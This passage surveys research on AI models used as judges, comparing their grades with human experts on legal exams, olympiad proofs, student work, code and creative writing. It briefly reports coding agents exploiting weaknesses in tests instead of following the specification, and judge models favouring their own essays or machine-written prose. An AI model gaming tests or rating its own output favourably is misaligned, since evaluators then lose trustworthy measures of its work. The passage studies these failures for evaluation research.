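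Legal experts have to work to reach agreement even on a narrower question. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) wanted an expert to judge whether selected passages from a case supported a finding that a state had violated human rights. Four legal experts first had to agree on what "supports" meant. They labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process in three more rounds of four, two and three decisions.

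Court outcomes can make bad reference labels. Namazov and colleagues found that an older dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights labelled 5,263 cases as "no violation", and only 1,143 of those labels were right. Most of the others were inadmissible cases, in which the court never decided whether there had been a violation, so an AI judge scored against those labels would have correct answers marked as wrong.

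### Korean judgments and a Polish exam

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by treating the court's conclusions as correct. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean district court judgments, all from cases in which the law leaves the judge no discretion over the outcome. A language model turned each judgment into a tree with the claim at the top, for example that an insurer must pay out for a death. The issues on which the claim depends, such as whether the death had an external cause, are below it, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The researchers inspected the 300 test cases and fixed errors by hand.

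The AI judge takes one issue at a time and decides whether an answer mentions it and whether the answer reaches the court's conclusion. An answer earns 5 points for the right final order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues, and up to 3 for resolving them correctly. An answer with the right order that mentions three of four issues and resolves two of them correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.

Two groups of licensed lawyers scored answers to 44 problems in the same way, and Krippendorff's alpha between the groups was 0.87. Half of the score depends on the final order, which is easy to check, so the lawyers may have agreed less about individual issues. Among the ten AI judges, the GPT and Gemini models had alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Google's open Gemma 3 model had an alpha of 0.53 in its 12-billion-parameter version and only 0.20 in its 4-billion version. The best AI judges were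 useful, but they agreed with the lawyers less than the two groups of lawyers agreed with each other.

Agreement was much worse in the Polish study. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the written part of the 2025 exam. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each marked the scripts. Each cell gives the three models' scores in the order listed above.

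| Criterion (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so the committee failed all three scripts and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o and the committee roughly agreed on the language of the two stronger scripts. Their totals for GPT-4.1's script differ by 51 points, 50 of which come from provisions and facts.

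The committee found faults that the judge missed. Claude's script cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1's cited irrelevant case law and addressed a legal problem that the facts did not raise. The committee said of GPT-4.1's script that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and admitted that the scripts had initially given its members the same impression. A score of zero out of 30 for provisions seems defensible even though the scripts cited some real ones, because those mostly came from the case description. The judge's 28 for Bielik is much harder to defend, since the committee found no legal interpretation in that script.

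As Karp and colleagues summarise it, the committee's assessment contradicts itself. It marked Claude down for naming a single adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one. The committee also probably knew that AI systems wrote the scripts, which may have made it stricter. Neither problem could plausibly explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

The rubric is probably the most important difference between the Korean and Polish studies. A LEGIT judge compares an answer with the court's conclusion on a named issue. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had to decide how many points out of 30 to give for the use of "existing, necessary and applicable laws". Karp and colleagues say in their results that it also received the correct legal analysis, though their description of the workflow mentions only the criteria and the scripts. Even if it did, it was not required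 to check each script against the analysis point by point.

The studies used different AI judges, but that explains less of the difference in their results. GPT-4o was an older model by 2025, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't much newer, agreed with the Korean lawyers well enough for Lee and colleagues to use it for their main results. Sample size limits what each study can prove. Forty-four problems give a usable estimate of agreement, while three scripts can reveal a gross failure but are too few to show how often it happens. The Polish study also gives no figure for agreement between examiners.

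LEGIT's higher agreement comes with limits on what it measures. A good argument that the court never considered gets no points for issues, and the dataset leaves out cases in which judges have discretion. The lawyers and the AI judges agreed on whether an answer matched the court's reasoning, which is a narrower question than whether it was good legal work.

### When experts barely agree

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties and the mediator in 330 real Chinese civil disputes. They then had AI rate each simulated mediation on a five-point scale for the parties' satisfaction, their consensus on the main issues, and the risk that the dispute would still go to court. To check the AI ratings, three legal experts scored 50 cases for each measure. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

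| | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.344 | 0.529 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the experts | 0.358 | 0.519 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o and the experts | 0.302 | 0.533 | 0.704 |
| GLM-4-Plus and the experts | 0.229 | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| Two AI judges | 0.409–0.557 | 0.820–0.905 | 0.679–0.765 |

The comparison favours the AI judges, because Chen and colleagues compared them with the majority of three experts but compared the experts with each other in pairs. The paper's Pearson correlations allow a rough correction. If two experts correlate at 0.356 on satisfaction, a fourth expert would correlate at about 0.47 with the average of the three. GPT-4o reached 0.48, DeepSeek 0.38 and GLM 0.30. On litigation risk, a fourth expert would reach about 0.72, and the AI judges reached 0.68 to 0.72. By this estimate, the AI judges were about as good as another expert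 on litigation risk and slightly worse on consensus, while only GPT-4o matched another expert on satisfaction.

A model's agreement with the experts on satisfaction means little for any single case, because one expert's rating hardly predicts another's. The question itself may be the problem, since a simulated disputant may have no true level of satisfaction to rate. The model was also told that it was the disputant and asked for its "genuine internal feeling", while the experts had to infer from outside how satisfied the simulated person was.

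Averages over many cases are more informative. Satisfaction averaged 35.0 out of 100 when all parties behaved competitively and 61.1 when all collaborated, a gap wide enough that it could remain even if the ratings were very noisy. The gap between collaborating and compromising was only 2.4 points, which a slight bias in the judge could produce. The judges agreed more with each other than with the experts on satisfaction and especially on consensus, so they probably share some errors.

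### An error in one direction

Raw agreement can be high even when nearly all the errors are in the same direction. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, and the agency's official answers. GPT-4o scored a model's answer against the official one, giving 1 if it was correct and complete enough and 0 if not. Two of the paper's authors checked the verdicts on answers that GPT-4o itself had written. They weren't lawyers, but they worked from the official answer and the relevant law, and their kappa with each other was 0.88.

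The judge agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed only 0.9%. Humans marked 72.0% of the answers correct, but the judge passed 62.1%, so its score understated GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points. Almost all the answers it passed were correct, but so were 28% of those it failed.

According to Chae and colleagues, the judge wrongly failed answers mostly because the official answers were short. When a model gave more detail than the agency had, the judge treated the extra detail as a mistake. The few answers it wrongly passed were generic and left out something specific, such as the ministry responsible. A hand-checked sample could be used to correct the scores, but a model that writes fuller answers will probably lose more points this way, and the check covered only GPT-4o's answers.

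GPT-4o was far too lenient on the Polish scripts and too strict on the fire-safety answers, including its own. It marked the fire-safety answers too literally against a short official answer. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict therefore depends on the task as well as the model, as it did for the medical judges.

### Panels for German exams

Zubaer and colleagues assembled 81 public-law cases from a German exam preparation course, each with a model solution averaging about 7,000 words. They asked 32 language models to write full legal opinions on the cases. Three open judges (GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored each opinion against the model solution, and the opinion's final score was the median of the three.

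The researchers also gave the judges answers whose scores should have been obvious. The model solution scored 100 on every case, while the solution to a different case and a copy of the facts both scored 0. The judges were therefore not rewarding legal prose just for being fluent, which was useful to check after the Polish result. The test is easy, though, because a judge given the model solution needs no legal knowledge to spot an answer to the wrong case.

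The judges disagreed most about good essays. GPT-oss gave Claude Opus 5's essays an average of 70, DeepSeek gave them 74 and Qwen gave them 90. For the four weakest models, the three judges' averages were never more than 4.6 points apart. Each average covered 81 essays, so random errors can't account for a 20-point gap, and Qwen was applying a more generous standard. All three judges still ranked Claude first and Gemini 3.7 Flash second. The judges also favoured their own essays, but correcting for this lowered those essays' scores by less than three points and didn't change the order of the models.

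A median limits the effect of one unusual judge, but it doesn't show which judge applies an examiner's standard. Zubaer and colleagues cite other work on that question. GradeLegal compared 27 models with examiners' marks on German scripts and found that pooling models raised quadratic weighted kappa by as much as 0.15 over the best single model. Agreement was much higher on public law than on criminal law, so a panel validated on one may fail on the other. *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared its judge with a pool of human markers and found a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60.

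Pooling judges did not help in the medical study by Buckley and colleagues, where most of the panel was too strict. It may work better on long essays, where each judge may miss different things.

### Finance, consulting and other occupations

*ProfBench* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, takes an approach close to LEGIT's for reports in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote criteria for each task and decided whether each response met them, producing more than 7,000 verdicts for testing AI judges. Such a test could show that a judge is good at spotting a missing cost estimate but poor at assessing a recommendation.

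OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) evaluates finished work as a whole. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis, and require products such as a brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experienced professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict their choices. It agreed with the professionals on 66% of comparisons, while the professionals agreed with each other on 71%.

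The grader therefore did slightly worse than a second professional would. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and does not use it to replace the professionals. The 66% is an average over very different kinds of work, so a law firm would need the figure for legal tasks before relying on the grader.

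## Mathematical proofs and code

When an AI judge and a human rater disagree about a proof or a program, someone can often settle it by checking a step or running the code. A law firm, by contrast, can seldom prove an automated grader wrong about a brief.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 answered a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried functions of the form ax + b, found that g(x) = 5x works, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, and it is easy to check that it satisfies the equation, because applying g twice gives 25x, which equals 5x + 20x. But o3 never ruled out functions of any other form, so its proof would earn little or nothing in a competition,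 and an AI judge or human rater who passes it has made a mistake.

AI judges agree with people almost perfectly when they only have to compare a final answer with a known one. The task is mostly to recognise equivalent answers, such as "all real numbers except −4" and the same set written as a pair of intervals. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for 800 answers, and it agreed with the experts on 791 (98.9%, a kappa of 0.98). Eight of the nine mismatches were correct answers that it rejected.

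But models often reach the right answer with an invalid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on final-answer problems with and without requiring a valid proof. The requirement lowered o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8%.

A computer can check a whole proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as practically certain, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. But formal proofs need far more detail than mathematicians normally write. The checker also gives no credit for a promising idea in a failed proof and doesn't flag a valid proof that is needlessly complicated. In some undergraduate problems, turning the text into a formal statement is a large part of the exercise.

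In 2025, models were also much worse at writing formal proofs than proofs in ordinary language. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of the problems they tested. A private system had reached 50% with formal proofs. So people or AI judges still had to read most proofs.

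### An average of thirty grades

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, a judge that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs. Its prompt contains the problem, a correct solution, marking guidelines and the proof to grade. It gives 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 otherwise. They tested it on 840 proofs that 14 models had written for 60 problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Human experts had already marked the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 7.

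The models' average scores from ProofAutoGrader correlated with their average scores from the experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Each average covers 30 problems. If the judge's mark for a single proof were typically off by two points out of seven, in a random direction, the error in a 30-problem average would be about 0.4 points, or 5% of the maximum score. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the advanced problems ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so such a judge's averages would still correlate with the experts' at about 0.95.

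One model also strongly affects the advanced figure. Google's own olympiad system scored 65.7%, 28 points ahead of the next model, and accounts for about 60% of the variance in the experts' scores, so any judge that noticed its lead would get a high correlation. Luong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 170 internal systems they had built while developing the olympiad model and found a correlation of 0.87. Those systems were probably closer in ability, which would make them harder to rank.

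On individual proofs, the 840 pairs of grades show that ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". Those grades are only one point apart, so the mistake barely affects the ranking, but it can distort a weak model's score. Claude Opus 4 earned 2.9% on the advanced problems, about 6 of the 210 available points. Ten undeserved points for partial progress would raise it to 7.6%. Luong and colleagues say that ProofAutoGrader does tend to overestimate scores, which a correlation wouldn't reveal.

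They also describe much larger individual errors. In one proof, a model had shown that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and concluded that B ≥ C. That doesn't follow, and the step invalidated the proof, but ProofAutoGrader often misses such errors. In another, a model solved a geometry problem by a method the marking guidelines didn't cover. Its main lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply, and the rest was complete. The human expert gave it 6 out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution as wrong.

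For these reasons, Luong and colleagues base their main results on expert marks and recommend that people verify any individual grade. They also released 1,000 marked proofs for testing judges, sorted into four roughly equal categories. Without a reference solution or guidelines, o3 chose the right category for 54.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.3%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They attribute the drop in agreement partly to the missing reference material and partly to scoring single proofs instead of averages, but the test changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. They describe olympiad graders as typically consistent but don't report how often their own agreed, so there is no human figure for comparison.

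### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from a correct solution to each problem, picked a target mark at random and inserted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, that would reduce the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded each solution independently.

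On a scale from 0 to 7, the experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within a point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 models on these solutions, and all had a kappa below 0.70, even with the correct solution and the marking scheme in the prompt. Without that material, the best model reached 0.53.

These kappas are imprecise because they come from 48 solutions to only six problems, so the experts' lead over the strongest judges may be partly due to chance. Their lead over most of the other judges is too large to be due to chance. With the marking scheme and a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a kappa of 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 had 0.20.

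Most of the judges that Ospanov and colleagues report in detail were too generous. On average, Kimi's marks were 2.2 points above the experts', those of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, were 1.7 points above, and Gemini's were 1.4 points above, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's were 0.7 points below. A proof with a planted error is still mostly correct and written in an expert's style, so a judge that relies on its general impression will overrate it.

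Ospanov and colleagues also tried the ProofAutoGrader prompt with these four models. Kappas for single attempts ranged from 0.19 to 0.52, although the same prompt had given correlations above 0.9 for model averages. The comparison is a little unfair to the prompt because it was running on different models and, if Ospanov and colleagues kept its four permitted marks, could never give the 3 or 4 that some solutions deserved. But much of the gap probably comes from having to grade each proof correctly instead of ranking the models that wrote them.

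Asking a judge to justify each possible mark worked better than asking it for a single mark. In MABGrader, a model writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, then, acting as judge, rates how fair a chosen justification is from 1 to 5. It repeats the rating step many times, and a formula picks the next mark to test, favouring marks that have scored well or rarely been tried. Gemini's kappa rose to 0.63 and its average overmarking fell to 0.3 points. DeepSeek, already the best of the four models, reached 0.66, no higher than it got with an ordinary prompt and a majority vote of 16 attempts. All four remained below the experts' 0.76. The method also needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

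### Yes-or-no verdicts on proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges, using a larger set of proofs and a simpler grading question. Their Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for high-school competition problems. Thirteen graders, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

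A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error. This is very different from preferring different chat answers, and clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented these oversights. If graders err independently, 90.4% agreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time.

With 5% of the labels wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of them. GPT-5 matched 89.3% in a single attempt and 90.8% when it took the majority verdict of five attempts. After allowing for the wrong labels, its accuracy would be about 94% and 95% respectively, roughly the same as a human grader's. Both figures would be lower if GPT-5 overlooks the same errors as people.

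Dekoninck and colleagues call models human-level judges on this evidence, which is reasonable for GPT-5 but less so for the rest. The test set had 292 proofs, so the margin of error on 89.3% is about 3.5 points. The human figure comes from a different set of proofs, and people probably graded some of those in a pilot phase, while the instructions were still changing. Graders could also decline proofs that were too convoluted, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

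Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge could score 64% by rejecting everything. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 64.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%. Dekoninck and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on the graders' labels, and its single-attempt accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The test proofs resembled the training proofs, and the improvement was smaller on other kinds of problem.

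Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges of their own and one another's proofs. Three of them were least accurate on their own proofs; o3, for example, judged only 76.9% of the proofs it had written correctly. A model that misses a gap while writing a proof may well miss it again while judging.

After the graders had marked several hundred proofs, the interface began to show them a list of possible flaws compiled by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. Such a list could pull their labels towards the model's opinion, as suggested labels did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on community conversations. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini, acting as a judge, agreed with the graders before and after the change, and found no significant difference. The mix of problems was also changing over that period, so they could have missed a small effect.

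Several differences could explain why models match people on the Open Proof Corpus but not on Trojan-Bench. Judges decide whether a proof is correct on the corpus, but how many points it deserves on Trojan-Bench, and a judge can recognize that a proof is flawed and still deduct the wrong number of points. Reference material also seems to matter more for assigning points. GPT-5's accuracy on the corpus was 89.3% without the official solution and 89.0% with it, but most models did worse on Trojan-Bench without the solution and the marking scheme. The errors also differ, because models made those in the corpus while trying to solve the problems, whereas people designed those in Trojan-Bench to be hard to see.

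A judge that grades proofs imperfectly can still help choose among them. o4-mini solved 26% of a set of hard problems in a single attempt. It solved 36% when it wrote eight proofs per problem and graded each one to select the best, and 47% when it selected the best by comparing the proofs in pairs in a tournament. Landesberg found a similar advantage for direct comparison when GPT-5 chose among chat answers.

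### Grading students' proofs

In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an AI judge often found real mistakes but penalised them more than people did. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and the judge each graded the same 30 student submissions to one five-part proof question from an undergraduate computer science course, using the course's rubric. The judge consisted of three copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two graded each part and the third chose between their results.

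| Agreement on solution quality | Two teaching assistants | Graduate assistant and judge | Undergraduate assistant and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 86.67% | 67.33% | 62.67% |
| Part A | 96.67% | 100% | 96.67% |
| Part E | 93.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

The judge did as well as the assistants on the first part and far worse on the last, which depended on the earlier ones. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that graders of later parts must decide how to treat the consequences of an earlier mistake, and that the assistants made allowances the judge did not.

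When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. When the judge disagreed with them, it had often correctly found an error but treated it as more serious than they did. It also penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor.

Checking the proof can settle whether it contains an error, but the course's teachers have to decide whether that error is "major" or "minor". The judge was therefore wrong by this course's standard, though another course might accept its marks. Telling the judge about the course's conventions would probably bring its marks closer to the assistants'. The study covers one question and one model that was already dated in 2026, so its percentages may not carry over to other courses.

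The same strictness was useful in written comments. Thirteen former assistants ranked anonymous comments on the submissions. In the 81 cases where the judge, the graduate assistant and the undergraduate assistant had all commented, the rankers put the judge's comment first 28 times, the graduate's 25 times, the undergraduate's 15 times and the option of writing their own 13 times. They liked the judge's comments less when neither assistant had commented, often because the solution was correct and the judge's long remarks were unnecessary. So a judge that exaggerates real differences can still write good comments for a person to edit.

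The judge in this study was too strict, while most of the judges on Trojan-Bench were too lenient, possibly because the types of error differed. A judge can easily see that a student skipped a step and then only has to decide how much it matters, but planted errors are hard to spot, and a judge that misses one gives full marks.

### Correct code that judges reject

A computer can check a program by running it on test cases and comparing the results with the expected ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used this to study judges without human raters. They paired each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three standard benchmarks with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models then had to decide, without running anything, whether each program met its written requirement. As in JudgeBench, the labels don't depend on anyone's preference.

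The models often rejected correct programs, and usually did so more often when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a repaired program if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of Python functions.

| Judge | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
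|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o gained very little from its strictness. It accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longest, but its balanced accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python tasks, the longest prompt cut the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

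These prompts asked for the verdict before the reasons, so a model that answered in that order gave its verdict before writing any reasoning that might have made it more careful. The request for an explanation and a repair probably led the model to expect an error. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made far fewer errors when it solved maths problems itself before judging other answers to them.

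Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the stated reason was a wrong algorithm, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 13.2% cited a nonexistent boundary mistake, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Some of the rejections may be fair, because a short description can leave unclear what a function should do with an empty list, and a careful reviewer might object to a program that the benchmark counts as correct. Such ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the rejections, since changing the prompt nearly tripled GPT-4o's rejection rate on the same programs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

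An AI judge's claim that a program fails is easier to verify than its claim that an essay is unconvincing. Someone can test the claim that a function breaks on negative numbers, for example, by calling it with one. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the judge's repaired version on tests before accepting the judge's verdict.

### What developers choose

Tests can't show which of two working programs a developer would prefer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 judges with those developers had made during their own work, using about 500 pairs from each of three situations. In code completion, the developer picked one of two suggestions for the next piece of code. In editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two results. In chat, the developer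 asked a question and chose between two replies.

| | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, consistent verdicts only | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Best judge, all pairs | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The top row leaves out pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The middle row appears to count those pairs as errors. The best judge in each column differs between the two rows. Position bias made a large difference. Judging by its figures, GPT-5 changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the editing pairs.

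Mittal and colleagues overstate the human lead, which they put at 12.4 to 22.5 points. They compare the majority vote of several annotators with single judges, and they use the judges' lower scores, which include the contradictory verdicts. Against the scores in the top row, the human lead on chat is less than three points. The human figures also come from only 30 pairs in each situation, so a score of 66.7% represents 20 matches and could easily be off by 15 points or more.

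A third of the time, even the annotators couldn't tell which edit the developer had chosen. They may not have known what the developer was planning to do next, or what the rest of the team expected. An AI judge also lacks this information, which causes much of its disagreement with developers.

To find out which features drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues compiled a list of features from annotators' notes and a model's descriptions of the answer pairs. A model then labelled which answer in each pair had more of each feature. The researchers fitted one statistical model to predict the developers' choices from these labels and another for each judge's choices. If a feature has a larger weight in the judge's model than in the developers', the judge overvalues it. The reliability of these weights depends on how accurately the model labelled the features.

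Eight features differed significantly across the three situations. The main gaps that Mittal and colleagues describe are:

- In completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code fits the required function and too little to whether it is explicit and clear.
- In editing, they also undervalued clarity. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges check mainly whether the edit made the requested change, while developers also want the code to be easier to read.
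- In chat, judges liked explanations of the code more than developers did, and cared less about whether the answer dealt with the particular problem.

One completion task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One suggestion set the first day's result explicitly and started its loop on the second day, while the other, which was shorter, handled every day in the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict chose the shorter one. Neither choice is a mistake. The preference for long explanations in chat looks more like the length bias that earlier studies found in general conversation, and it would affect the training of a coding assistant if these judges supplied the labels.

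### What tests leave out

A program can also pass the tests while breaking the rules of the task. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines tests with an AI judge. It asks coding agents (models that write, run and revise code on their own) to build 20 complete software projects from written specifications. Tests determine 80% of the score, and a code review for violations that tests can't catch determines the other 20%. In the review, scripts find explicit violations, such as the use of a forbidden library, and a language model looks for subtler ones, such as exploiting a weakness in the tests instead of following the specification.

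This division leaves the judge only the questions that running the code can't settle, but the judge's errors can still have a large effect on the scores of weak projects. On the hardest projects, the agent Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.9 out of 100 on the tests and 83.2 on the review. The review supplied about two-fifths of its final score of 42.2, which would be much too high if the judge had missed many violations. The score could also be too low, since the judges in Jin and Chen's study often added requirements that the task didn't contain.

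Experienced developers reject a good deal of code that passes its tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a software project) reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes). The share they would accept was 24 percentage points below the automated grader's score.

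The automated grader in that study was a test suite, not an AI judge, so the gap doesn't directly measure how well AI judges agree with maintainers. It does show a limit of using test results as reference labels. A test suite checks whether the code produces the right results on chosen inputs, but a maintainer also has to consider whether the change duplicates something already in the project, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether someone else will be able to modify it later. An AI judge that reproduced the test results exactly would agree perfectly with the test suite and still approve far more changes than the maintainers did.

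## Creative writing and other matters of taste

Creative writing has no equivalent of the test suite that can check a program's output. Its reference labels consist entirely of people's opinions, so it helps to know how much people agree with each other before asking whether an AI judge agrees with them.

### How far readers agree

Psychologists who study creativity often use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) describe its rules in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* Experts in the field rate the works independently, without knowing who made them, on a scale with at least three levels. They receive no criteria, because the technique relies on each expert's own sense of what is creative. The researcher averages the ratings and treats the average as the standard. Panels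 have two to forty members, about ten on average, and researchers often report a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9. Reliability here means roughly how well the panel's average ratings would correlate with those of a second, similar panel.

A panel's average rating can be reliable even when its members disagree a lot. If ten experts' ratings correlate with each other at only 0.29, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.8. A judge that perfectly reproduced the panel's shared opinion would correlate with a single expert at about 0.53.

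Agreement varies widely in other studies of taste. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, had two annotators score short literary texts after meetings to align their standards. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the quality being scored and the kind of text. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, report a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for one trained rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

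The lowest figures come from Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which crowd workers rated how responsive and how guarded chatbot replies were. With about three workers per reply, the reliability of their average rating was only 0.18 for responsiveness and 0.43 for guardedness, which implies correlations of about 0.07 and 0.20 between two individual workers.

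### Weak agreement on stories

The early evidence on AI judges was discouraging. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty and colleagues built a test of creative writing and applied it to stories averaging 1,400 words. According to Sawicki and colleagues, the study found language models worse than human experts at both writing the stories and judging them.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested a later judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from other users' premises, and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 more each. The 115 volunteers, who didn't know who had written each story, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Llama rated them using the same definitions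 of these qualities, one quality at a time.

On the human-written stories, Kendall's tau between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks on six of the eleven qualities. Readers saw little difference between the two sets, rating the machine-written stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The other nine differences could easily have been chance.

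Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it looks more like a preference for machine-written prose in general. Bavaresco and colleagues suspected such a preference but couldn't confirm it. This evidence is stronger because the readers and the judge applied the same criteria to both kinds of writing. However, 105 of the 115 volunteers were native Italian speakers, and those who read in Italian saw the human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have removed some of the difference between human and machine prose.

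The conclusion that AI judges are "fundamentally unreliable" for assessing creativity without people goes further than the evidence, which comes from one open model from 2024. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, so the human averages are noisy. If two readers correlate at 0.25, even a judge whose scores matched the average opinion of a huge crowd would reach a tau of only about 0.45. The judge also bunched its scores at the top, which lowers the correlations. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity. Bunching can't explain the failure on surprise, though, because the elaboration scores were just as bunched and had the highest tau.

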